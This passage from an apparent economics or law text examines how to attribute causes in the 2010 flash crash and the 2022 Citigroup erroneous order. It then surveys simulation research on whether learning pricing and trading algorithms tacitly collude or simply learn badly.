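The safeguard pauses trading when a chain of orders would otherwise move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders can submit, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price.

The five-second pause looks like an accidental test of a rule change. With the same traders on the same afternoon, one rule changed and prices stopped falling. About 40,000 contracts of the fund's order were still unsold, so the order's presence alone was evidently not enough to keep prices falling. Nobody could have learned much about the value of American companies in five seconds, either. The pause is therefore reasonable evidence that the way people were trading had kept the decline going.

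The flash crash is much weaker evidence of the pause's effect than a real test would be, because we can't observe the same afternoon without the pause. The safeguard operates only after an extreme price movement, when low prices are likely to attract buyers anyway. It also stops trading, gives people and programs time to reconsider, and replaces continuous trading with an auction, all at once. Chupilkin's language-model traders usually did better with auctions of this kind than with continuous trading, so the auction might have helped even without the delay.

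The timing was also more complicated than the official account suggests. Aldrich and colleagues examined the market millisecond by millisecond and found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. Prices turned clearly upwards only after a separate system, the public feed that reports SPY trades made outside the exchanges, stopped for five seconds. These trades made up close to a fifth of SPY's volume that day.

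From 2:42:45, near the start of the steepest fall, some reports on this feed arrived late. The rules at the time required a "late" label only after a 90-second delay, so for three and a half minutes the feed mixed current prices with old ones. Anyone watching it would have seen the price of SPY jump up and down. Aldrich and colleagues counted 878 quarter-second intervals that day in which reported prices differed by more than 50 cents. None of the other 33 days in their sample had more than one such interval.

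Fast traders may have stopped buying because they no longer knew the correct price, and returned when the feed recovered. In that case the pause might have helped only by giving the feed time to catch up. But the late reports could equally have been a result of very heavy trading and had no effect on the crash. Aldrich and colleagues treat both explanations as open.

The pause applied only to the E-mini futures contract, which recovered while unpaused shares continued to fall. More than three minutes after the pause, Accenture's shares reached one cent. Comparing the two markets isn't a fair test of the pause, because an individual share has fewer buyers than the E-mini to begin with. Even a perfect test would only help explain what stopped the fall, which may have little to do with what started it.

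### The fund and the fast traders

When the staff report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", but he described markets going "into shock" when the fund's program started selling. The public also suspected the high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

Kirilenko and colleagues could study these traders because they had the account number behind every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. Traders in this market have no official roles, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three earlier days, its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its volume, and it stayed close to that position from minute to minute. The researchers called the 16 busiest intermediaries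 "High Frequency Traders" and the others, about 190 on an average day, "Market Makers". The remaining accounts were small traders, long-term buyers, long-term sellers, or "opportunistic" traders, a group that probably included many arbitrageurs. The researchers identified the intermediaries using only the earlier days, so they could test how these accounts behaved in the crash without having selected them for that behaviour.

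For each second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. They then checked whether this relationship changed while prices were collapsing, and found that it did for the Market Makers. For the High Frequency Traders, only one of the estimated relationships changed significantly, and a test of all of them together showed no clear difference from the earlier days.

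This is good evidence against the idea that the fast traders' programs malfunctioned or that their owners panicked, but it doesn't show that they played no part in causing the crash. Shop B's program in the bookshop spiral also did what it always did. A normal way of trading that is harmless when buyers are plentiful can be destructive when they are scarce. On the earlier days, the fast traders made 34% of all immediate purchases at the best available price, but 58% of the last such purchases before the price rose. They were similarly over-represented among sellers just before the price fell. A textbook market maker, by contrast, buys from impatient sellers and waits. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from their comparison of holdings and prices, because holdings and prices affect each other.

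The trading figures allow a rough guess at what would have happened if more patient traders had replaced the fast ones. The fast traders' 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and all intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. During the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, so patient traders with the same limits couldn't have absorbed the difference. They might have softened the last part of the fall, though, because the 2,000 contracts that the fast traders sold off near the end were nearly twice as many as all the buy orders left in the book at the pause.

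The figure of 34,000 counts more against the fund, because its program sold about 35,000 contracts in the same minutes. Without the program, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had traded as they did. But some buyers bought only because the price had fallen, and some sellers presumably sold for the same reason. Subtracting the fund's sales from the total therefore doesn't show what would have happened without the program, which a but-for test requires.

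Investigators disagree about how the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the program only posted orders and waited for buyers, so it never forced the price down by taking the best bid. Kirilenko and colleagues cite later work by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading data and found that about half of the orders were market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price is available.

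Aldrich and colleagues studied the question with a simulation of two identical fast traders and an agent that stands in for everybody else. This ordinary agent buys, sells and posts orders at random. When the price drops by two steps within two turns, a fast trader sells to everyone at the best bid and posts new orders one step lower, which can prompt the other fast trader to do the same. The rule works the same way when prices rise. To represent the fund, the researchers raised the ordinary agent's probability of selling from 50% to 54%. A run counts as a crash if the price moves by 5% within a minute.

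| Turns that go to ordinary trading | Runs that crash without the fund | Runs that crash with the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

This is in effect the two-by-two table of the two tests, applied to a model market. When half the turns go to ordinary trading, removing the fund lowers the crash rate from 68% to 53%, whereas raising ordinary trading to 80% of turns lowers it to 2%. The mix of traders is part of the structure, and in this model it affects the crash rate far more than the fund does. In the bottom row the crash is overdetermined, so removing the fund does not change its rate.

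It is unclear how far this applies to the real market. The researchers programmed the fast traders to turn two small price falls into a collapse unless somebody interrupts them, so it isn't surprising that collapses follow when no other traders are present. The simulated fund also sells at a steady rate, whereas the real one sold faster as volume rose. Aldrich and colleagues say that other models could produce the same crashes, and claim only that a nervous market and a large order, executed in this way, are enough to explain the day's events.

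They also compare 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when CME handled more message traffic than on any previous day. Markets were under similar strain and prices followed a similar path in the early afternoon, but there was no crash, so strain and heavy traffic are not enough by themselves to cause one. The comparison can't show that the fund made the difference, because too much else had changed in the fifteen months between the two days, including the rule on labelling late trades.

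### Broken links between markets

In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call "suggestive evidence" for a more structural explanation. In normal times, arbitrageurs buy in the market where a large seller is active and quickly resell elsewhere, which gives the seller access to buyers in every market. Menkveld (2017) explains on his website that if they stop, the seller reaches only local buyers, and a sale that all the markets together could have absorbed overwhelms one of them. The fund would then have been harmed by the crash as well as suspected of causing it, since it had to sell at prices it had helped to depress.

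Their evidence is that prices for the same asset stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, the stocks whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. One would expect that order if the broken links between venues caused the crash, but also if selling pressure hit some stocks earlier than others and caused both the divergence and the crash.

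Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown of the link between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27, more than two minutes after the steep fall in the futures market began. The broken link therefore can't have started the fall, though it may have made the final minute much worse.

Aldrich and colleagues add that communication between the markets kept working. Until the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey responded to price changes in Chicago within about 8 milliseconds, close to the minimum that the speed of light allows. They suspect that the arbitrageurs had reached the limits on their positions. An arbitrageur who keeps buying futures and selling shares in a market that moves only one way builds up large positions in both, and every trading firm limits the size of these. After the pause, SPY cost more than the E-mini for about three minutes, at times by five index points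 or more. Anyone able to take on larger positions could have easily profited from this gap, so it seems that hardly anyone was able to.

If this is right, no arbitrageur did anything wrong, since a position limit is a sensible precaution. Replacing one arbitrageur with another who had the same limit would have made little difference. The problem was that many of them reached their limits at about the same time.

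CME Group, the futures exchange, argued that the E-mini market kept handling orders properly while the share markets failed. It noted that, at the height of the incident, the E-mini's price range within a minute was at times only 20% of SPY's. CME had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the figure comes from around 2:45 to 2:50 p.m., largely after the E-mini had hit its low. Aldrich and colleagues find that futures prices in Chicago fell before share prices did.

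### The case against Navinder Sarao

The 2010 staff report did not attribute the crash to manipulation. In February 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with fraud and *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. The CFTC also brought a civil case. Sarao's program typically placed 600 contracts at each of the fourth to seventh best prices on the sell side of the E-mini book, 2,400 in all. Other traders would see signs of heavy selling to come and might lower their prices.

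The CFTC alleged that on 6 May his orders amounted to between $170 million and over $200 million of "persistent downward pressure". It said that for a time they made up 20–29% of the sell side of the order book and nearly equalled the whole buy side. These figures don't measure how much of the crash his orders caused, because their effect on the price depended on how other traders responded to them.

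Aldrich and colleagues estimated that response from 34 days of trading. On average, 2,400 extra sell orders at those price levels lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The price fell about 500 basis points before the pause. Even if Sarao's orders had produced the full effect every five seconds throughout the four and a half minutes, the total would have been less than one basis point. A more complex method, which lets prices, trades and waiting orders influence one another, gave a maximum effect of about 0.02 basis points over two minutes.

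The simpler estimate was also statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May. That would happen if Sarao was spoofing heavily on a day when prices collapsed for some other reason. Similar imbalances had appeared on several days in late April and early May, and the CFTC accused him of manipulating prices on at least twelve days, only one of which had a crash. Aldrich and colleagues concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that his orders had caused it.

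This shows fairly convincingly that spoofing on Sarao's scale was not sufficient for a crash. It is less convincing on whether the crash would have happened without him. The regression measures his average effect over many mostly ordinary days, but the but-for question is about a single afternoon when almost all the buyers had gone. In the Shapley calculation, his separate effect could be close to zero while his interaction term with the fund and the fast traders was still large. The simulation can't test this because its traders look only at past prices, so orders waiting deep in the book could not influence them, even if real traders watched such orders closely.

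Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a chain of this kind, in which programs noticed the imbalance and withdrew. But they also argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. He would then be a cause of the crash but not to blame for it in Chockler and Halpern's sense. Aldrich and colleagues add that the market would be alarmingly fragile if such a small trader could have this effect. The government's theory would then be a finding about the market's structure at least as much as about Sarao.

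No court settled any of this. Sarao originally faced 22 counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison (*Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). After a long fight against extradition, he pleaded guilty on 9 November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's (2016) summary of the plea agreement, he admitted a scheme to defraud other E-mini traders by giving a false impression of interest. He was also to surrender nearly $13 million (Morris, *Fortune*, 2016).

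The day after the plea, a Reuters story in Fortune, *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), described Sarao as admitting to charges "that he contributed to" the crash. That goes further than the two counts, spoofing and wire fraud, neither of which requires a crash. Spoofing depends on the trader's intent when placing the order, and the offence is complete whatever the market does next. Wire fraud requires a scheme to deceive people. The evidence of intent was strong. Sarao had emailed a programmer about wanting to "spoof" the market down, as BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* recounts. But because he pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which experts could have argued over the order book.

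Causation could still have come up at sentencing, since US guidelines for fraud count financial harm that the offence caused and the offender could reasonably have foreseen. The government originally recommended 78 to 97 months, according to The National. But by January 2020 Sarao had helped prosecutors understand spoofing and catch others doing it, and they asked the judge not to send him back to jail. She sentenced him to the four months he had already served and a year of home detention. The leniency rewarded his cooperation, so the sentence, like the conviction, does not show whether he caused the crash.

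### Why nobody could remove one trader

To run the replacement test on Sarao, an investigator would have to remove his orders and let everyone else respond to the market without them. Deleting his orders from the record is easy but not enough, because the remaining orders came from people and programs that could see his. If a program withdrew its bid in response to heavy selling, the edited record would still show the withdrawal, even with the selling removed.

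A proper replay of the crash would require the trading programs, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that outside analysts had no access to their specifications. Human traders would also have to make their decisions again without remembering what happened. The studies therefore compared the crash with averages from other days, a model market and a calmer day, each of which differs from the crash by much more than one trader.

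Investigators would also have to agree on a reference agent. The government's case compares Sarao's presence in the market with his absence, but one could instead compare him with an honest seller who kept the same orders at the same distance from the market price. Everyone else would have seen an identical order book, so his illegal intention would have made no difference unless buyers reached those orders. For the fund, the alternative could be no sale or a more careful sale of the same 75,000 contracts. The staff report emphasizes that the fund's program ignored price and time, which suggests a comparison with the more careful sale. A hedge of that size is lawful, and nobody expected the fund to stay out of the market.

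### Citigroup's mistaken order

Regulators had a much easier task after a brief fall in European share prices on 2 May 2022. A trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the bank's systems.

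At 8:56 a.m., the order system showed the trader 711 warnings in a pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system let traders override. Blocks that nobody could override stopped $248 billion of the basket, and a later check removed a little more. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm to be sold in small portions over the rest of the day. Further controls suspended many of the orders while the algorithm ran, but the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries by 9:10, when the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

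The replacement test needs no simulator here, at least for the mistaken sales. The obvious reference agent is the same trader entering the correct figure, who would not have made the $1.4 billion of unwanted sales. The regulators knew what the trader had intended, and the bank's logs recorded every warning, block and click. In 2010, by contrast, the relevant intentions and programs belonged to many competing firms.

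The sales would also have been prevented if Citigroup's London desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket, as the New York desk had had since 2013. The harm has the same form as the bookshop spiral, because it required both the trader's typing error and the missing limit. But Citigroup employed the trader and designed the controls, and it acted in the market as a single agent, so the FCA could hold it responsible without dividing the blame any further. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) added £33.9 million, partly because the bank had breached the PRA's rules on algorithmic trading.

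Neither regulator had to prove that Citigroup caused the fall in the index. The FCA rule requires firms to have systems that prevent mistaken orders, or any other behaviour that "may create or contribute to a disorderly market", so weak controls are a breach even if no disorder follows. The FCA wrote only that the incident "coincided" with the fall. Working out how much of the 4% fall came from Citigroup's sales, and how much from other traders reacting to them, would have required replaying the market, which was as impossible as it had been in 2010.

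Even so, the market's reaction probably accounts for most of the bank's loss. A firm that sells shares by mistake and can buy them back at the same price loses little more than its trading costs. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of what it sold, which suggests that its sales pushed prices down and that it then paid more to buy the shares back. It was a public holiday in the UK, so there may have been fewer buyers than usual. The $48 million also excludes the losses of investors elsewhere in Europe who sold at low prices during those minutes, soon before prices recovered. Other traders gained what these investors lost, and the FCA's notice does not include an estimate of the amount.

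## Pricing algorithms that learn to charge too much in simulated markets

Economists can rerun a simulated market as often as they like, whereas nobody could rerun the flash crash with one of its suspected causes removed. Many have used such simulations to test whether pricing programs that learn by trial and error end up charging *supracompetitive* prices, meaning prices above those that competing sellers would settle on. They often do, but the cause is disputed. The programs may be engaging in *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another without any agreement. They may also just learn badly, or two sensible programs may produce high prices together.

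### Q-learning and the pricing game

Most of these experiments use *Q-learning*, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table in which each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total present and future profit from taking action a in situation s. After every round, it updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

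Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and δ is the weight of the next round's profit relative to this round's. The learning rate α determines how far a single result moves the estimate. If α is 0.15, the new estimate is 85% old estimate and 15% new evidence. In most rounds, the program takes the action with the highest estimate. In the others, it *explores* by choosing an action at random, because otherwise it might never correct an estimate that was too low.

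Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two such programs in a market. Each sells its own version of a product that costs 1 to make. In every round, the programs simultaneously choose from 15 prices, and some but not all customers go to the cheaper seller. The situation s is the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 entries. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93. The programs explore in every round at first, then less and less often. A run ends when both programs' preferred prices in every situation have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

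To measure the harm, Calvano and colleagues use the *profit gain*:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

The profit gain is the sellers' average profit at the end of a run minus the competitive profit, divided by the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. It is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. It was 85% in the combination examined most closely. Monopoly profit in this market is 51% above competitive profit, so a gain of 85% means that the sellers earned about 44% more than they would have in competition.

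In about half the runs with that combination, each program was playing a best response to the other, and the average loss from playing something else was only 0.2%. Gross errors in learning therefore don't explain these prices.

### The forced price cut

Most economists call high prices collusion only if a seller that undercuts the others would suffer for it later. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues let the pricing programs finish learning, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both carry on as usual.

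When one program was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13% in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program's price would fall to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The program that made the cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and cutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

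Forcing one program to cut its price helps an investigator find what is keeping prices high. A record of two sellers charging 1.78 for a year looks the same whether or not a price cut would have started a price war, but a forced cut shows how the other program would respond. If its response makes cutting unprofitable, the high price is sustained by a strategy stored in that program's table. If it doesn't respond, something else must be keeping the price up, such as a fault in how the programs learn.

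Calvano and colleagues also tested cases where retaliation is impossible or pointless. Programs with no memory of past prices can't respond to a price cut, and retaliation doesn't deter programs that put little weight on future profit. Both kinds priced almost competitively. With δ at 0.35 instead of 0.95, for example, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from the coarse price list alone.

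They also ran a replacement test, although their purpose was to find out whether firms could train such programs in advance. They paired each trained program with one from another run. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. An investigator who swapped one seller and measured prices immediately would conclude that this seller had caused most of the harm. Swapping the other seller instead would implicate that one, and measuring after the recovery would seem to show that neither was responsible. Each agent contains its own strategy, but that strategy is of little use without the partner it developed with.

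*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) challenges the evidence from the forced cut by showing that strategies with no reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that after a small forced cut, both programs set prices below the forced one in the next round, which is hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level.

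However, other researchers found that the programs also respond with low prices when a rival *raises* its price. *Algorithmic collusion*, a later paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), accepts this finding and calls it puzzling, but points out that some textbook collusive strategies do the same. The finding suggests that a program may simply have low prices stored for most unfamiliar situations. Such a program would still make price cuts unprofitable, which is enough to keep prices high, but calling its response "punishment" would overstate what it does.

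In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) sharpen the probe. They copy a running market, force a price cut in one copy, and give both copies the same random draws, so any difference between them comes from the cut. They also add a baseline that the original probe lacked. In this game, a seller that maximises only its current profit responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price 0.29 to 0.44 times as much. The Q-learning programs lowered theirs 1.3 times as much, and the cut was unprofitable. This is good evidence for a strategy inside each program in this particular market.

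### Faults in learning

Programs can also reach high prices with no such strategy. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a few programs that buy, store and sell electricity with batteries. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin argue could result from too little exploration rather than too much sophistication.

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) varied what the programs learn from. The sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make, and customers pay up to 10. The programs ignore future profit, so the threat of retaliation can't explain high prices. An *asynchronous* program updates only its estimate for the price it charged, while a *synchronous* program also updates its estimates for every other price by calculating what each would have earned against the rival's actual price.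 Two synchronous programs soon reached the competitive price, just above 2, but two asynchronous programs stayed far above it.

Asynchronous programs can get stuck at high prices. Suppose both sellers charge 8 and split a single unit of demand, so each earns 3. Charging 7.90 would win every customer and earn 5.90. But both programs tried 7.90 earlier, when the rival was charging 5, and earned nothing, so their estimates for 7.90 fell below 3. Because they learn only from prices they charge, they keep charging 8 and never correct those estimates. A synchronous program would calculate the 5.90 after one round at 8 and undercut its rival. The rival would do the same, and the price would fall towards cost.

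Asker and colleagues found that more exploration helped only a little, even though a program that occasionally charged 7.90 at random would correct its mistake. Random prices also cost the firm money. Building in the assumption that customers don't buy less when a price falls was far more effective, because it lets a program correct some estimates for prices it hasn't charged.

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues trace much of the problem to the programs' initial estimates of what each price would earn. Asker and colleagues had set these estimates very high, a standard way to make a program try every price, since each one it tries earns less than estimated. Calvano and colleagues compared this method with neutral initial estimates and random exploration, using programs without memory in a market where the cost was 1 and the monopoly price 2. Prices ended up well above cost with high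 initial estimates, but with neutral estimates and random exploration they almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

When Calvano and colleagues gave the programs a memory and a heavy weight on future profit, programs that explored at random earned more than 80% of monopoly profit, and forcing one to cut its price provoked retaliation. Programs with high initial estimates and either no memory or little weight on future profit also charged high prices, but retaliation did not sustain those prices. Calvano and colleagues call the first kind of high price genuine collusion and the second spurious, though the two look alike in a price record.

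Although their papers' titles suggest less agreement, both groups find that random exploration lowers the prices short-sighted programs charge, and that patient programs can keep prices up by retaliating. Asker and colleagues add that much of the excess in patient programs' prices remains when the programs can't respond to past prices, so retaliation doesn't explain that part.

### Programs that fall into step

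The sellers get stuck at 8 only if both have made the same mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain why independent programs might keep making the same mistake as each other. They study Q-learning programs in a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected than if both did.

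Suppose two sellers each earn 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 4 and the other earns nothing. When both charge the low price, each program's estimate of what that price earns falls quickly towards 1, because the program charges it in nearly every round. Its estimate for the high price, say 2, hardly changes because the program rarely charges that price. Once the low-price estimate falls below 2, the program switches to the high price. Both programs switch at about the same time because they have had about the same experience, and each then earns 3. Eventually one program tries the low price at random and earns 4, and the cycle starts again.

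Each program in effect compares earning 1 at a low price when the other seller's price is also low with earning 3 at a high price when the other's is also high. Neither seller can choose between those outcomes alone. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link *spontaneous coupling*, and it requires neither memory nor observing the rival. If the programs explored more, each would learn that a high price earns nothing against a rival's low price, and both would settle on the low price. Updating the estimates for both prices in every round also helps them get there. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) accepts that independent experiments can produce correlated prices, but objects that a calculation based on average behaviour can't explain the recurring random swings in simulations.

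Here a forced price cut would not trigger retaliation, because a program without memory can't respond to a particular round. Prices stay high because the two learning processes are correlated, which is a property of the pair. If one seller used a better program, the correlation should break. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov ran a test of this kind in *Collusion by mistake* and found that some more sophisticated programs exploit the seemingly collusive ones. They conclude that better algorithms may sometimes solve the problem instead of making it worse. Their result also means that the owner of a program that learns poorly has a reason to replace it, unlike the owner of a program that profits from genuine collusion.

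### Speed and realism

Even genuine collusion in a simulation may never occur in a real market. Learning took 850,000 rounds on average at the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, learning would take about eight years.

Den Boer and colleagues argue that learning this slowly undermines the model under its own assumptions. The programs are meant to maximise discounted profit with δ = 0.95, which gives the first 14 rounds half of the total weight and the first 90 rounds 99%. A firm with this objective would be indifferent to what happened after 850,000 rounds. In a simplified game with only two prices, they also found that learning often failed to reach a collusive strategy, and that many of the high prices at the end of runs did not result from one. They add that the profit gain can rise for reasons unrelated to collusion.

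The published version of *Artificial Collusion* objects to the simulated setup itself. Both sellers have to use the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and price list. They also have to keep using it, even though the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried performed better. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate all this, and ordinary cartel law already prohibits such agreements. If den Boer and colleagues are right, the agents' similarity would be part of the cause of the harm, and the people who arranged that similarity would be at fault.

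Calvano and colleagues had conceded that the speed of learning was an open problem, but they reply that prices begin to rise long before learning ends, that firms could train programs in advance, and that retrained pairs recover quickly. In 2023 they also cited work by Kevin Frick in which a different learning method reached genuine collusion much faster. Den Boer and colleagues cite a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from a training environment to a market. The rematching experiment supports both sides, because coordination collapsed at first and then returned faster than it had originally developed.

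Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, raise a similar objection to long learning periods and identical sellers. The objection applies to most of the evidence from Q-learning but is weaker against mathematical results that cover whole classes of algorithms.

### High prices without threats

In the cases so far, high prices have come either from retaliation or from a failure to find a profitable price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can also arise without either, which many economists have assumed is impossible.

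Their argument depends on *regret*, the difference between what a program earned and what it would have earned by always charging the single price that was best in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm guarantees that average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the rival does. A stricter standard, *no swap regret*, also rules out improvements such as "whenever you charged 8, you should have charged 7". Earlier researchers had shown that prices become competitive if both sellers meet the stricter standard, and had suggested it as a definition of fair competition.

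In a simple example, two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make. In each round, one customer buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, the "learner". The second picks a random price between 0 and 1 in every round and never looks at the first seller's price.

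If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the learner will come to charge about 0.50 and earn 0.25 per round. The random seller makes the sale when its own price is below 0.50. This happens half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per round. Customers pay 0.375 on average, in a market where they should pay almost nothing.

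The second seller can do better with a different fixed lottery over prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated the best one numerically and found that each seller earns about 1/e, or 0.37, so customers pay about 0.74. If prices can take any value, a short calculation gives the same figure. Let the second seller choose its lottery so that its price exceeds p with probability 1/(ep), for every p between 1/e and 1. Whatever price the learner charges in that range, it earns p × 1/(ep) = 1/e. It is therefore indifferent, and a tiny adjustment to the lottery makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The second seller then makes the sale whenever its own draw is lower, and its average revenue is

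$$\int_{1/e}^{1} p \cdot \frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp = \frac{1}{e}$$

The second seller's lottery includes high prices often enough that the learner's best price stays high. If the second seller instead charged slightly less than the learner every time, this could work for a while, but the learner would then shift to lower prices that earned more, and the two would undercut each other down to cost. The learner's ordinary adaptation to its market keeps prices high, as a threat does in a cartel, though nobody programmed a threat.

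Neither program appears to be at fault. The learner does as well as it can in the market it faces, and may even meet the stricter standard of no swap regret. The second seller can't threaten anyone, because its prices don't depend on what others do. If the learner has no swap regret and the second seller uses its best lottery, neither could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other algorithm. If one program were forced to cut its price for one round, the second seller would not respond, and the learner would hardly respond because its choices reflect a long history.

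The replacement test attributes the harm mainly to the seller that sets its price by lottery and ignores its rival completely. Replacing that seller with a second no-swap-regret learner makes prices competitive. If a copy of the lottery replaces the learner instead, customers pay the lower of two independent draws, which averages 0.60, so most of the harm remains. The test does not settle whether the lottery's owner is at fault. An owner who chose the lottery because it would keep the learner's price up seems more blameworthy than one who tried a few pricing policies and kept the most profitable.

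The second owner is a realistic possibility, because the result doesn't depend on finding the best lottery. Against any no-regret learner, every policy that earns the second seller at least as much as uniformly random pricing leads to high prices, and the learner shares in the profit. If the second seller earns an average of c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could have earned an average of at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, so an algorithm without regret must earn about that much.

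These guarantees are small. For random pricing, the proof ensures the second seller only about 1% of monopoly revenue, and the figure of 0.74 comes from calculations with up to 200 possible prices. The model also assumes that customers buy the same amount at any price up to the maximum, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the result to markets where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, as long as demand is sensitive enough to price.

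The second seller ignores its rival's prices, but Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that this is usually not what causes the harm. Their sellers estimate demand from noisy sales figures. An *oblivious* seller considers only its own prices and sales, while an *informed* one also considers its rivals' prices. When two oblivious sellers explored at a rate that would suit a monopolist, three runs of the same market ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and somewhere in between. Persistent exploration made prices competitive, but the experiments permanently reduced the sellers' revenue.

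Replacing one of Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers with an informed one was enough to make prices competitive. The informed seller also earned more than the oblivious one, so every seller has a selfish reason to become informed. The oblivious sellers keep adjusting their prices to their estimates of demand, while the lottery seller commits to a fixed pattern and its rival adjusts. That commitment, more than the lack of information, seems to explain why the harm can last in the lottery seller's model but not in Wu and Zeevi's.

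### Trading programs

The distinction between retaliation and faulty learning also matters in financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulate several trading programs that have private information about what an asset is worth. The programs profit by trading on this information, but large orders move the price towards the asset's true value and so reduce the profit on each unit. The traders would therefore earn more in total if they all placed smaller orders. In Tran and Yu's version with two traders, the competitive order is 0.71 per unit of the asset's value, and reducing it to 0.53 maximises joint profit, raising profits by an eighth. Other people in the market pay for this, and prices reveal less about what the asset is worth.

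The programs reached high joint profits in two ways. According to the technology news site The Decoder, calm markets with many passive investors led them to use cartel tactics. They held back, and responded aggressively when prices suggested that another trader had not held back. The second way, which the site calls "artificial stupidity", involves no retaliation and comes from a learning bias that all the programs share.

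Suppose a cautious order earns 10 on average and an aggressive one earns 11, but random trading by others moves the result by up to 2 for the cautious order and up to 6 for the aggressive one. If the first aggressive orders happen to earn 5, the program stops placing them and never corrects its low estimate. If they happen to earn 17, the program keeps placing them and its estimate soon falls to about 11. Only underestimates last, and they affect aggressive orders more because their results vary more. When every program has this bias, they all trade cautiously and earn nearly what a cartel would.

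Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading. To test whether learned punishment or a shared bias explained this, Tran and Yu forced one trader to trade more aggressively for a single period. Its rival did not react, and the deviation earned an extra 23% of a period's competitive profit. Traders that gave no weight to future profits, and so could not have been holding back to avoid retaliation, traded even more cautiously than a cartel. When the programs also learned from orders they had not placed, the bias disappeared, as it had for Asker and colleagues' sellers. In a market with much less random trading, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable. The results therefore support a shared bias more clearly than learned punishment.

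### The two tests applied to each market

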